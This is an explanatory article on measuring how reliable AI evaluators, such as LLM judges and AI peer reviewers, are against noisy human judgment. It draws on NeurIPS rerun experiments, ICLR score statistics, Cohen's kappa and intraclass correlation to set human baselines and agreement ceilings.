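# Setting reliability baselines for AI evaluators when human judgment is noisy

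## What an AI evaluator is compared with, and why that is uncertain

An AI evaluator is a model that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects work, in place of a person or beside one. The most common kind grades the output of other AI systems. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a new chatbot answers better than the old one has another model compare their answers, because people would need weeks to read them all. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented uses of such "judges" in industry. Other evaluators oversee agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer on their own. When OpenAI's coding agent Codex requests permission to act outside its sandbox, the closed-off area it normally works in, a separate agent grades the request and decides whether to allow the action.

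Conferences have turned to AI reviewers, which are evaluators that judge scientific papers, because of the volume of submissions. ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, involved over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, according to Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. The largest deployment so far was at another conference, AAAI-26, which added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Opinions differ on how good AI reviews are. The computer scientist James Zou, in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), rates AI as strong at catching checkable errors, such as a number in a table that contradicts the text, and weaker at judging whether a result is new or important. Seven months later, King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews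 were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct.

The usual way to test an AI reviewer is to count how often its verdicts match those of human reviewers. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of an AI reviewer built on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, with the real decisions of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. When instructed to reject in cases of doubt, the AI reviewer matched the conference on 74% of papers. Human committees agreed with each other at a similar rate in 2021, when NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, sent some of its papers to two separate committees. Their decisions matched on 73% of the papers that were not withdrawn.

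We can't tell from these two numbers whether the AI reviewer is good. The version that Yamada and colleagues finally adopted, without the instruction to reject, matched only 65% of decisions on papers from 2017 to 2024, but the margin of error was about ten points either way, a range that includes the human figure. The AI and the humans also judged different papers at different conferences. The accepted ICLR papers were final, polished copies, while the rejected ones were original submissions, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

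Better data would fix those problems, but disagreements between an AI reviewer and a committee would still be hard to interpret. The AI may be wrong, the committee may be wrong, or the paper may be so close to the line that either verdict would be reasonable. If King and Worthington are right about the quality of AI reviews, some of the disagreements are human mistakes, and training the AI to agree with committees more often would make it worse. Agreement can also mislead, because two reviews can reach the same recommendation while finding entirely different problems in the paper, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*.

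Human performance is still the natural comparison. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues argue in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* that AI tools should be compared with the documented record of peer review, not an ideal version of it. That seems right for deciding whether to replace or supplement people. But someone must have measured that record, and an AI that faithfully copies human verdicts will also copy any unfairness in them.

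### How a conference reviews a paper

Much of the evidence on human disagreement comes from peer review at machine-learning conferences. Authors normally submit papers anonymously. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read, and each paper goes to several reviewers. Each reviewer writes strengths, weaknesses and questions, and gives a numerical recommendation. The form for the NeurIPS competition track, for example, uses a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

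The NeurIPS (2026) timetable gave reviewers four weeks to review papers. Authors saw the reviews on July 22 and had five days to reply. Authors, reviewers and the area chair then discussed the paper for a week, and the reviewers and area chair continued for another week without the authors. The area chair is the senior reviewer who reads a paper's reviews and recommends a decision. According to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), their judgment "largely determines our program". That year, area chairs also began writing an initial summary before the authors replied, setting out which concerns would decide the outcome. At ICLR, reviewers make an initial recommendation and, after the discussion, a final one that may differ. According to ICLR's guide for senior area chairs, they keep standards consistent across area chairs and help decide borderline papers. On the hardest papers, they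 consult the program chairs, who run the whole process.

"Agreement with humans" can mean agreement with a reviewer's first score, with a recommendation after discussion, or with the committee's decision, and people agree to different degrees on each. For single reviewers, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that when one set of reviewers ranks one paper above another, independent reviewers rank the pair the same way 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An AI that predicts committee decisions needs a different baseline. Post-discussion scores are a doubtful baseline for either purpose, because by then the reviewers have read each other's reviews and may have persuaded each other.

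Some of the human judgments that an AI evaluator is compared with are now also made with AI help. In an anonymous survey after ICML 2026, Dudík found that 22.5% of the responding reviewers who were banned from using language models had used one anyway.

### Noise and bias

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein introduce the subject in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with teams at a shooting arcade. Each team has one rifle, and each of its five members fires one shot. If all five shots land close together but well off the bull's-eye, the team is biased. Something is pushing the shots the same way, and an onlooker could predict roughly where a sixth would land. If the shots land all over the target, the team is noisy, and the onlooker could predict very little.

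For reviewers, noise is scatter between judgments of the same item that should have been the same. Bias is an error that leans the same way across many judgments. Prestige bias is an example: reviewers judge the same work better when its authors or institution are well known. Kahneman gave the relation between the two in an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*:

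mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, or their typical distance from that average. Suppose a paper deserves a 5 out of 10, and half of all possible reviewers would give it a 4 and the other half an 8. The errors are −1 and +3, so the bias is their average, +1. Each error is 2 away from that average, so the noise is 2. The mean squared error is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5, which equals the bias squared plus the noise squared, 1² + 2².

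Averaging several reviewers' scores reduces noise but not bias. With n independent reviewers, noise² falls to 4/n while bias² stays at 1, so four reviewers bring the total error down from 5 to 2, and sixteen bring it to 1.25. No number of reviewers from this pool can bring it below 1, because they all share the lean towards high scores. Yamada and colleagues saw something similar when they pooled five reviews from the same model. With a single review, their AI reviewer accepted 45% of the papers that the conference had rejected; with five, it accepted 42%, a change well within the margin of error.

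An organisation can measure noise, but not bias, without knowing the right answer. Kahneman recommends a "noise audit", in which the organisation gives the same realistic case to several interchangeable employees and measures how much their answers differ. Executives at one insurance company expected underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the audit found differences of 55%. The audit would not detect bias, because underwriters who all charged a fifth too much would still agree with each other.

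Kahneman uses "noise" only for *unwanted* variability, in organisations that mean to give consistent judgments, and notes that a team of people with different expertise should not give identical ones. Both kinds of disagreement occur within a single conference. An area chair hopes that a statistician and an experimentalist will find different flaws in a paper, but the variability is noise if acceptance then depends on which of the two happened to review it.

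### Reliability and validity

An evaluator is reliable if it gives the same answer each time it judges the same thing, and valid if that answer is right. The table shows four invented evaluators that each score two papers three times. The first paper deserves a 3 and the second a 7.

| Evaluator | Weak paper (deserves 3) | Strong paper (deserves 7) | Reliable? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 7, 7, 7 | yes | yes |
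| B | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | yes | no |
| C | 1, 3, 5 | 5, 7, 9 | no | on average |
| D | 4, 9, 5 | 2, 7, 3 | no | no |

Evaluator C is usable if it can be run many times and its scores averaged, though any single score may be two points off. Evaluator B is more dangerous because it passes every consistency test. Its errors of +2 and −2 also cancel out, so checking its average score would not reveal them.

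Real evaluators come close to evaluator B. Norman and colleagues had AI judges choose the better of two answers and presented each pair in both orders, so a judge with no position preference would pick each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, picked its favoured position about 69% of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so about 62% of the time. Both scored above 0.95 on test–retest reliability, where 1 means identical verdicts on every repeat.

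Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a judge of this sort to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading. They asked seven AI judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording, while others changed the right verdict, for instance by turning a method that may help in one river basin into one that helps in all of them. At settings where the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. These figures don't quite measure reliability and validity, because keeping a verdict through a rewording is a slightly stricter test than repeating it on the same text, but the gap between them is the one that separates A from B. Chen and colleagues add that pooling several runs makes verdicts steadier but gives no reason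 to expect a judge to notice more.

*APRES* (2026) reports that committees of AI models often disagreed with each other less than the human committees at NeurIPS did, and concludes that the models provide a more reliable and less random signal of paper quality. The lower disagreement does show that the signal is less random, but it does not show that the signal measures quality, because models that share a mistake agree just as well as models that are right.

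### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. The 73% figure comes from 764 NeurIPS papers. Both committees accepted 99 of them and both rejected 462, so they agreed on (99 + 462) / 764 = 73%.

Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two committees that each reject most papers will often reject the same one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One committee accepted 27% of the papers and the other 26%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.27 × 0.26 + 0.73 × 0.74 = 0.61. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.31. For single reviewers at journals, Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an average kappa of only about 0.17.

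Correcting for chance agreement can change how an AI reviewer compares with its baselines. A rule that rejects everything matches 65% of ICLR's decisions on the papers from 2017 to 2024, exactly as many as the AI reviewer of Yamada and colleagues, but the rule has a kappa of 0. The AI reviewer's published error rates give a kappa of about 0.33, the same as the human committees, although its percent agreement is eight points lower. Evaluators with equal kappas can still accept different shares of the rejected papers, which matters to an organiser with a fixed number of places. The AI reviewer accepted 45% of the papers that the conference had rejected, whereas the second NeurIPS committee accepted 17% of those that the first had rejected.

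This form of kappa suits verdicts. Scores are usually compared using correlation, which measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together but cannot detect a constant bias. Suppose reviewer A gives three papers 4, 6 and 8, and reviewer B gives them 1, 3 and 5. Each reviewer's scores lie −2, 0 and +2 from their own average, so the correlation is (4 + 0 + 4) / √(8 × 8) = 1, which is perfect even though B scores every paper three points lower.

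The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items rather than between reviewers. If the variance between papers is 4, the variance between two reviewers' averages (6 and 3) is 4.5, and nothing else varies, the intraclass correlation is 4 / (4 + 4.5) = 0.47. Some versions of the measure ignore differences in reviewers' averages and would give 1 here, so a published value is hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers used.

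### The order of the work

These measures are of little use for judging an AI evaluator without a human result for comparison. Organisers therefore start with the human baseline, which is the measured performance of human reviewers on the same task, with its margin of error. They get it from rerun experiments, which give the same items to two independent groups of reviewers. They then compare the AI with the human reviewers by treating it as one more reviewer of the same items.

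Because people and AI can make the same mistakes, the next step is to run known-answer tests, for example on papers with a planted error, where the right verdict does not depend on anyone's score. In swap tests, the tester changes one thing that should not matter, such as the author's institution, and checks whether the score changes. Repeat runs show how much the evaluator's own answers vary. These tests can all be done outside a working review process, but only a trial within one will show whether reviewers and area chairs rely on the evaluator too heavily or ignore it. The last step is to set a pass mark, the measured performance that the evaluator must reach before anyone uses it for a given decision.

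## Measuring how much human reviewers disagree

The most direct way to get a human baseline is to have a second committee review the same papers, because a single round of review doesn't show what another committee would have decided. NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021, and most of what we know about agreement between whole committees comes from those two experiments.

### How to run a rerun experiment

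The organisers first draw a random sample of submissions, because committees would disagree more often on papers picked for looking borderline than on submissions as a whole. Both NeurIPS experiments used about 10% of submissions.

Next, they need two groups of reviewers who cannot influence each other. Cortes and Lawrence, the 2014 program chairs, split the reviewers in half at random and split the area chairs by hand so that both halves had the necessary expertise (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The 2021 chairs made a separate split for each paper, recruiting two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers and dividing them at random between two copies of the paper (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). Different senior area chairs oversaw the two copies, and a reviewer who joined late for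 one copy could not work on the other.

The people involved should also behave as they normally would. Reviewers who know that a second committee is checking the same paper may take more care, or less. In 2014 the reviewers did not know which papers had a duplicate, but the area chairs did, and Cortes and Lawrence could not rule out that the area chairs treated those papers more kindly. The 2021 chairs kept the experiment secret from the area chairs too, and gave the copies the ID numbers of withdrawn submissions so nobody could spot a duplicate by its number.

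The experiment is harder to hide from authors, because they have to answer two sets of reviews. In 2021 they were told about it just before the reviews came out, and were instructed to answer each set independently and tell no one. Both conferences accepted a paper if either committee chose to accept it, although in 2021 a paper could still be rejected for a fatal flaw. This rule is fair to authors, but it gives them a reason to concentrate on the copy with better reviews. An organisation that grades chatbot answers doesn't have this problem, since no author replies to the grades.

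Rerunning reviews takes a lot of work. The 2021 experiment added about 10% to the conference's reviewing load and led it to accept 92 papers it would otherwise have rejected.

### NeurIPS 2014

Cortes and Lawrence duplicated 170 of the 1,678 submissions, and 166 of these went through the whole process. The committees decided as follows.

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
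| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The two committees disagreed on 22 + 21 = 43 papers, or 25.9%. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the chance that the first accepted a paper and the second rejected it would be 0.25 × 0.75. The reverse would be equally likely, so they would be expected to disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of papers. The actual disagreement rate was lower, but it was closer to the rate expected from random selection than to zero.

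Cohen's kappa supports the same conclusion. The committees agreed on 123 of 166 papers, or 74.1%. Committee 1 accepted 25.9% of the papers and Committee 2 accepted 26.5%, so they would agree by chance on 0.259 × 0.265 + 0.741 × 0.735 = 61.3% of papers. Kappa is therefore (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33.

The committees agreed less on accepted papers than either figure suggests. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers, and Committee 2 rejected 21 of them. Committee 2 accepted 44, and Committee 1 rejected 22 of those. Rerunning the conference would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The committees agreed more on rejections, since a paper rejected by one had only about a 17% chance of being accepted by the other. Overall disagreement is as low as 26% because most papers were rejected.

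Before the results came out, Cortes predicted 25% disagreement and Lawrence 20%, while the median guess in a public forecast was around 30%. These predictions were roughly right, but people were surprised by how much of the accepted list the disagreement affected.

A rerun measures reliability, not validity, so it would miss any prestige bias that the two committees share. As a rough check on validity, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations the papers had seven years later. Among accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had no detectable correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but these results fit the pattern in the table, where reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than at choosing among good ones.

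### NeurIPS 2021

By 2021 NeurIPS received over five times as many submissions as in 2014, and many researchers suspected that reviewing had become more arbitrary. Beygelzimer and colleagues analysed 882 papers that two committees had each reviewed, and found that the committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement. As in 2014, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if a different committee had reviewed the submissions.

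The 23.0% disagreement rate includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, all counted as agreement. Without them, the rate is 203 out of 764, or 26.6%, which gives the 73% agreement in the previous section. Neither rate is quite right for a comparison with 2014, when hardly any papers left the experiment early. Most of the withdrawn papers were probably weak, and two committees would have agreed to reject many of them, but not all. The comparable rate is probably between 23.0% and 26.6%, and nothing in that range suggests a large change since 2014.

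The committees were no more consistent in choosing the best papers. NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for a spotlight or an oral presentation, and the rest appear as posters. The two sets of committees made 48 spotlight recommendations, and in 26 cases (54%) the other committee rejected the paper. The rate for posters was 51%, so a spotlight paper was about as likely to be rejected by the other committee as a poster was. Only three papers received a spotlight from both committees. The other committee accepted all six papers recommended for oral presentations, but only as posters.

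Percent agreement can make reviewers look more reliable than they are when a decision is very selective. If NeurIPS had accepted only spotlights and orals, the committees would have disagreed on only about 5% of all papers, but they would have chosen just three of the same papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that this is 8% better than choosing at random, compared with 35% better at the real acceptance rate. They conclude that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary.

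One result suggests that duplicating papers affected the decisions being measured. The committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers and 25.8% of the others, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Some authors told the chairs that they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the higher scores. For 50 papers, authors commented only on the higher-scoring copy, and the committees accepted just two of those papers. Neglecting one copy may have lowered its chance of acceptance. It could also have made the two committees more likely to disagree, in which case the true disagreement is slightly lower than the measured one.

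### Margins of error

Another sample of papers would have given a somewhat different result. If the committees disagree on a share *d* of *n* papers, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*d*(1 − *d*) / *n*)

The margin of error for 2014 is 1.96 × √(0.259 × 0.741 / 166) = 0.067, or about 7 percentage points either way. For 2021, with 882 papers, it is about 3 points. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) gives ranges of 19.2% to 32.6% for 2014 and 20.2% to 25.8% for 2021.

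These margins are too wide to tell whether reviewing became noisier. The experiments' combined results are consistent with anything from a 10-point fall in disagreement between 2014 and 2021 to a 4-point rise. Beygelzimer and colleagues are right that they saw no evidence of an increase, but they could have missed a modest one.

Kappa has a wider margin of error than percent agreement. If the chance agreement *c* is treated as fixed, kappa's margin is the margin for percent agreement divided by (1 − *c*). For 2014 this gives 0.067 / 0.387 = 0.17, so the human baseline is a kappa of 0.33 ± 0.17. For the 764 papers decided in 2021, it is 0.31 ± 0.08. An AI evaluator with a kappa of 0.45 would be within the 2014 committees' margin of error, even though it would look clearly better than them.

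The claim that a rerun would change about half of the accepted list rests on even fewer papers, since each committee in 2014 accepted only about 43. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that between 38% and 64% of accepted papers would be accepted again.

An organiser can use the same formula to choose a sample size. If the committees are expected to disagree on about a quarter of papers, a margin of 5 points requires roughly 290 papers and a margin of 3 points requires 800. An organiser who mainly cares about the accepted list needs more, because 290 papers would yield only about 70 acceptances per committee, giving a margin of around 12 points on the share that the other committee also accepts. These margins don't account for flaws in the design, such as authors neglecting one copy of a duplicated paper.

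### What ordinary scores reveal

Few organisers can have hundreds of papers reviewed twice, but most conferences collect several reviews of every paper, and these contain some of the same information. If reviewers can tell papers apart, two scores for one paper should be closer together than scores for two different papers. Let *W* be the average variance among the scores of a single paper, and *B* the variance between papers' average scores, after removing the part that comes from having only a few reviews of each. The correlation between two reviews of the same paper is then *B* / (*B* + *W*), an intraclass correlation.

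*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) applies this idea to ICLR's public first-round ratings, which predate most of the discussion. In 2023, *W* was 2.27 and *B* was 0.73, for a correlation of 0.24. By 2025, *W* had fallen to 2.05 and *B* had fallen proportionally more, to 0.49, which lowered the correlation to 0.19.

So reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much as before, but the papers' average scores had moved closer together, and the same amount of disagreement now made it harder to tell the papers apart. The clearest change was at the top of the scale, where ratings of 8 (a clear accept) fell from 12.0% to 7.8% of all ratings. In 2025 about 60% of ratings were borderline, either a 5 (just below the acceptance threshold) or a 6 (just above it). Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell whether the new submissions were more mediocre or reviewers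 had become reluctant to give an 8.

ICLR 2027, whose reviews came out in late 2026, had more than twice as many papers as the year before. The conference also went from six rating levels to four, and from four reviews per paper to about three. Arbuzov and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how these changes affected decisions. They gave each simulated paper a quality, added enough random error to reproduce the real ratings, accepted the top 32% by average score, and then repeated the process with new errors. The table separates their counts from their simulated results.

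| | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counted** | | | |
| Reviewed papers | 4,833 | 11,423 | 40,458 |
| Reviews per paper | 3.75 | 4.05 | 3.09 |
| Rating levels | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Correlation between two first-round ratings | 0.245 | 0.193 | 0.156 |
| **Simulated** | | | |
| Accepted papers that a rerun accepts again | 56% | 54% | 47% |
| Top-tenth papers that the conference rejects | 13% | 16% | 25% |

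The coarser scale matters because it creates ties. With three reviews on four levels, 21% of the simulated 2027 papers had an average rating exactly at the cutoff, for example from two 2s and a 3, and the simulation chose among them at random. Between 2026 and 2027, the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell by 5.4 percentage points. Lower agreement between reviewers explains only 0.7 of those points, and the coarser scale and smaller number of reviews explain the rest.

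The simulated figures need more caution than the counts. In the simulation, a paper's "quality" means whatever its reviewers' ratings have in common, including any shared mistakes. The simulated conference also has no area chairs or discussion. The real 2027 ratings come from a snapshot taken early in the discussion period, when reviewers may already have changed some scores.

Huang offers a way to check this kind of estimate. Huang used ICLR's final scores to simulate pairs of committees for each year, then compared the 2021 result with the NeurIPS experiment. With four reviewers per committee, the simulated committees disagreed on 21.9% of papers, while the real ones disagreed on 26.6% of those they decided. The gap shrank to about one percentage point when Huang added randomness to the area chair's decision, which scores alone do not capture. Some mismatch is natural because the conferences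 differ, but it seems safer to treat estimates from final scores as a lower limit on disagreement.

Huang also found no robust trend in disagreement from 2017 to 2025. This does not contradict the falling correlation in the table, because Huang used scores from after the discussion, and Arbuzov and colleagues see no trend in those scores either.

### What discussion does to agreement

Among ICLR 2025 papers that were not withdrawn, the scores from two reviews of the same paper had a correlation of 0.15 before the authors' replies and the discussion, and 0.33 afterwards. The first figure is below the 0.19 given earlier because withdrawn papers mostly had low scores, so the remaining papers are more alike. Treating the final scores as independent judgments would make reviewers appear to agree about twice as much as they do.

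Reviewers raised 30% of the ratings and lowered 1.5%. They raised about half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below the same paper's other ratings, but lowered only one in twenty of those that were at least 2.5 points above.

Reviewers may raise their scores because a good reply corrected a mistake, and since authors only argue in favour of their paper, honest corrections would mostly be upward. To see what would happen without any new information, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a first round of reviews, then changed each score by copying a real change from a review with the same initial rating and a similar distance from its co-reviewers. Agreement among the simulated reviewers still rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of accepted papers that belonged on the accepted list fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Presumably the copied changes erased some low ratings that had been correct.

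The simulation shows that a rise in agreement is no evidence of better judgment, but it doesn't prove that real discussions do harm. Agreement in the real discussions rose more than in the simulation, to 0.33, and the extra increase may reflect what reviewers learned from the authors.

The NeurIPS 2021 experiment directly tests whether discussion brings reviewers closer to the truth about a paper, because its two committees held separate discussions. If it does, the committees should have moved closer to each other. The correlation between their average scores barely changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after. Some authors neglected one copy of their paper, which may have masked a small improvement.

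Grant reviewers show a more extreme version of this. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reported on panels that scored applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels, no better than chance, because each panel had settled on a different view.

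A human baseline for single reviewers should use scores that reviewers submitted before they saw anyone else's. A baseline for a committee's decision should come from a second committee that held its own discussion.

### Journals and grants

Agreement among reviewers is also low outside machine learning. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, and the average kappa was 0.17, which is the figure Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite. Agreement was no higher in the natural sciences than in the social sciences.

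Even these averages may be too high. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, which suggests that small studies were more likely to be published if they happened to find high agreement. When Bornmann and colleagues used a method that gives large studies more weight, the average intraclass correlation fell to 0.23.

These are figures for single reviewers, so they should be lower than the kappa of about 0.3 for NeurIPS committees. Averaging removes some of the noise. If single reviews correlate *r*, the averages of two separate groups of *n* reviewers correlate

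*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.16, as at ICLR 2027, and three reviewers in each group, this gives 0.48 / 1.32 = 0.36. The human baseline is therefore 0.16 for an AI evaluator that replaces one reviewer and 0.36 for one that replaces a committee of three. A low *r* also lowers the agreement ceiling, which is how well even a perfect evaluator could match human scores.

The lowest agreement was for NIH grant applications. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications and found no agreement about their quality. The outcome appeared to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. At the other extreme, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts who score applications for a large European fellowship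 programme, even before they confer.

Part of this range arises because, as at ICLR, reviewers agree less when the items are close in quality, even if each reviewer is just as careful. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* measured how often pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding. They agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. Some of that gap is expected by chance, since reviewers who reject most applications will often reject the same ones. Greater reviewer expertise did not change the gap.

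The choice of measure also matters. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues that Cohen's kappa makes journal reviewers look less reliable than they are, and recommends other corrections for chance. A baseline from another field, or from another mix of strong and weak items, may not apply, so the AI and the human reviewers need to judge the same items and be assessed with the same measure.

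### Carelessness or a real difference of view

If reviewers disagreed mostly because they were careless, an AI evaluator could improve on them by being thorough. If they disagreed because they had different views about what makes research valuable, thoroughness would not help, and there might be no single right answer for the AI to match.

To estimate how much of each score was personal, Cortes and Lawrence divided the 2014 scores into a view of the paper shared by all its reviewers (variance 1.28), each reviewer's general leniency or harshness (0.24), and a remainder specific to that reviewer and that paper (1.27). After removing leniency, about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

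More than half of the variation in scores may be specific to individual reviewers. If single reviews correlated at 0.5, the averages of two groups of three should correlate at 0.75, by the formula above. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55, which corresponds to only about 0.29 for single reviews. The variation that reviewers don't share includes honest differences of opinion as well as errors that one reviewer caught and another missed.

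Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior people on both sides of the 2021 disagreements to look at the other committee's reviews. In 48% of responses, they said the paper was borderline. In 45%, they stood by their own committee, and in the remaining 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Some of those who stood by their decision may have been stubborn, but in some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof.

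A related survey suggests that careful reviewing alone would not remove the disagreement. When co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed about which was better around a third of the time, even though few people could know those papers more thoroughly.

Individual reviewers overlook most of a paper's problems. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) split the public NeurIPS 2021 reviews into individual criticisms. They estimate that a single reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a large pool of reviewers would eventually find. When a second committee reviewed the same paper, it raised only 34% of a reviewer's points. A language model also compared the criticisms with the papers, and it classified 18% of the checkable ones as refuted by the paper. The model used the final versions of the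 papers, so authors may have fixed some of those problems after the review.

Some of this variety is useful. Bornmann and colleagues quote the view that too much agreement means an editor has chosen reviewers who are too alike.

It's hard to predict which reviewers will disagree. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders. It tested reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, among other factors, and most had only small effects on disagreement. Choosing reviewers by these characteristics is therefore unlikely to reduce disagreement by much.

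Liu and colleagues tried giving every reviewer the same checklist. They collected criticisms from past reviews, kept those that a reader can check against the paper, and grouped them into about 100 general questions, such as whether the paper compares its method with adequate alternatives. For each new paper, a language model answers the questions, and the paper's reviewers see the answers. This should reduce noise because reviewers start from the same set of issues, but it can add bias if they all neglect whatever the checklist leaves out.

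Liu and colleagues tested the idea mainly on simulated reviewers, using 30 papers each from NeurIPS and ICLR. For committees of three, the checklist cut the mean squared error by 58% on NeurIPS papers and 21% on ICLR papers. They measured error against the average score of a large pool of simulated reviewers without the checklist. Larger committees averaged out noise but not the checklist's bias, so committees without the checklist caught up at about ten reviewers for NeurIPS and five for ICLR. The simulation favours the checklist somewhat, because each reviewer without one was made to concentrate on a narrow set of issues. If real reviewers disagree because they value different things, a checklist would help them less.

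In a small test, 20 people each ranked two sets of three NeurIPS papers, one with the completed checklist and one without. Without the checklist, they put 48% of pairs in the opposite order to NeurIPS, about what guessing would produce. With it, they put 22% in the opposite order. Most of the improvement came from a fall in bias, while noise fell by only about a third. The participants were also much worse at the task than one would hope conference reviewers would be, so reviewers may benefit less from the checklist.

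## Comparing an AI evaluator with one more human reviewer

When several people have reviewed each paper, an organiser can treat the AI as one more reviewer. The organiser sets aside one person's score, averages the other people's scores, and measures how closely the set-aside score and the AI's score each agree with that average. Repeating this for every reviewer and every paper gives one agreement figure for people and one for the AI. If the AI's figure is at least as good, the AI predicts the other reviewers' average score about as well as a person does.

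Suppose four reviewers give a paper 3, 5, 6 and 6, and the AI gives it 5. The reviewer who gave the 3 is 2.67 points from the other three reviewers' average of 5.67, while the AI is 0.67 away. For either reviewer who gave a 6, the others average 4.67, so the reviewer is 1.33 away and the AI 0.33. For the reviewer who gave the 5, the others average exactly 5, which both the reviewer and the AI match. The AI is at least as close to the others' average as each reviewer is, but one paper can't show whether its score reflects the paper's quality or it gives every paper a 5.

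It is simpler, but unfair to the AI, to correlate its scores with the average of all the human reviews and judge it by how close the correlation comes to 1. The average still contains noise that no evaluator could predict, and another human reviewer's correlation with it would also fall well short of 1.

The opposite mistake makes the AI look better than it should. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how users rate language models, compared its AI judge with three human raters. It reports the average correlation between pairs of raters for the humans, but the correlation with the raters' consensus for the AI. A consensus is less noisy than a single rating, so it is easier to match. At ICLR 2025, two reviewers' final scores correlated at about 0.33, but one reviewer's score should correlate at about 0.47 with the average of four others. An AI that correlated at 0.40 with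 that average would seem better than a human reviewer if the baseline were 0.33, but worse if it were 0.47.

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, used a Llama model to classify how chatbots respond when users challenge their answers. The model agreed with a human expert at a kappa of 0.67, and two human experts agreed with each other at 0.58. Both figures measure agreement between two individual raters, but the model's figure comes from 320 responses and the human one from only 100 of those, so part of the gap may come from which responses were chosen.

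### The agreement ceiling

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calculates the agreement ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect evaluator could reach, for 8,655 ICLR 2025 submissions. It reports an intraclass correlation of 0.327 for a single reviewer, which means that 32.7% of the variance in single scores comes from differences between papers and 67.3% from differences between reviewers of the same paper.

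Each paper had 4.05 reviews on average. Averaging them leaves the differences between papers alone but divides the noise by 4.05, from 0.673 to 0.166. The share of variation that comes from the papers is then

0.327 / (0.327 + 0.166) = 0.663

Now imagine a perfect evaluator that gives every paper the score that a huge pool of reviewers would give it on average. Its scores have a variance of 0.327 and contain no noise. The human averages have a variance of 0.493, and their noise has nothing to do with the evaluator, so the two sets of scores have a covariance of 0.327. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

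0.327 / √(0.327 × 0.493) = √0.663 = 0.81

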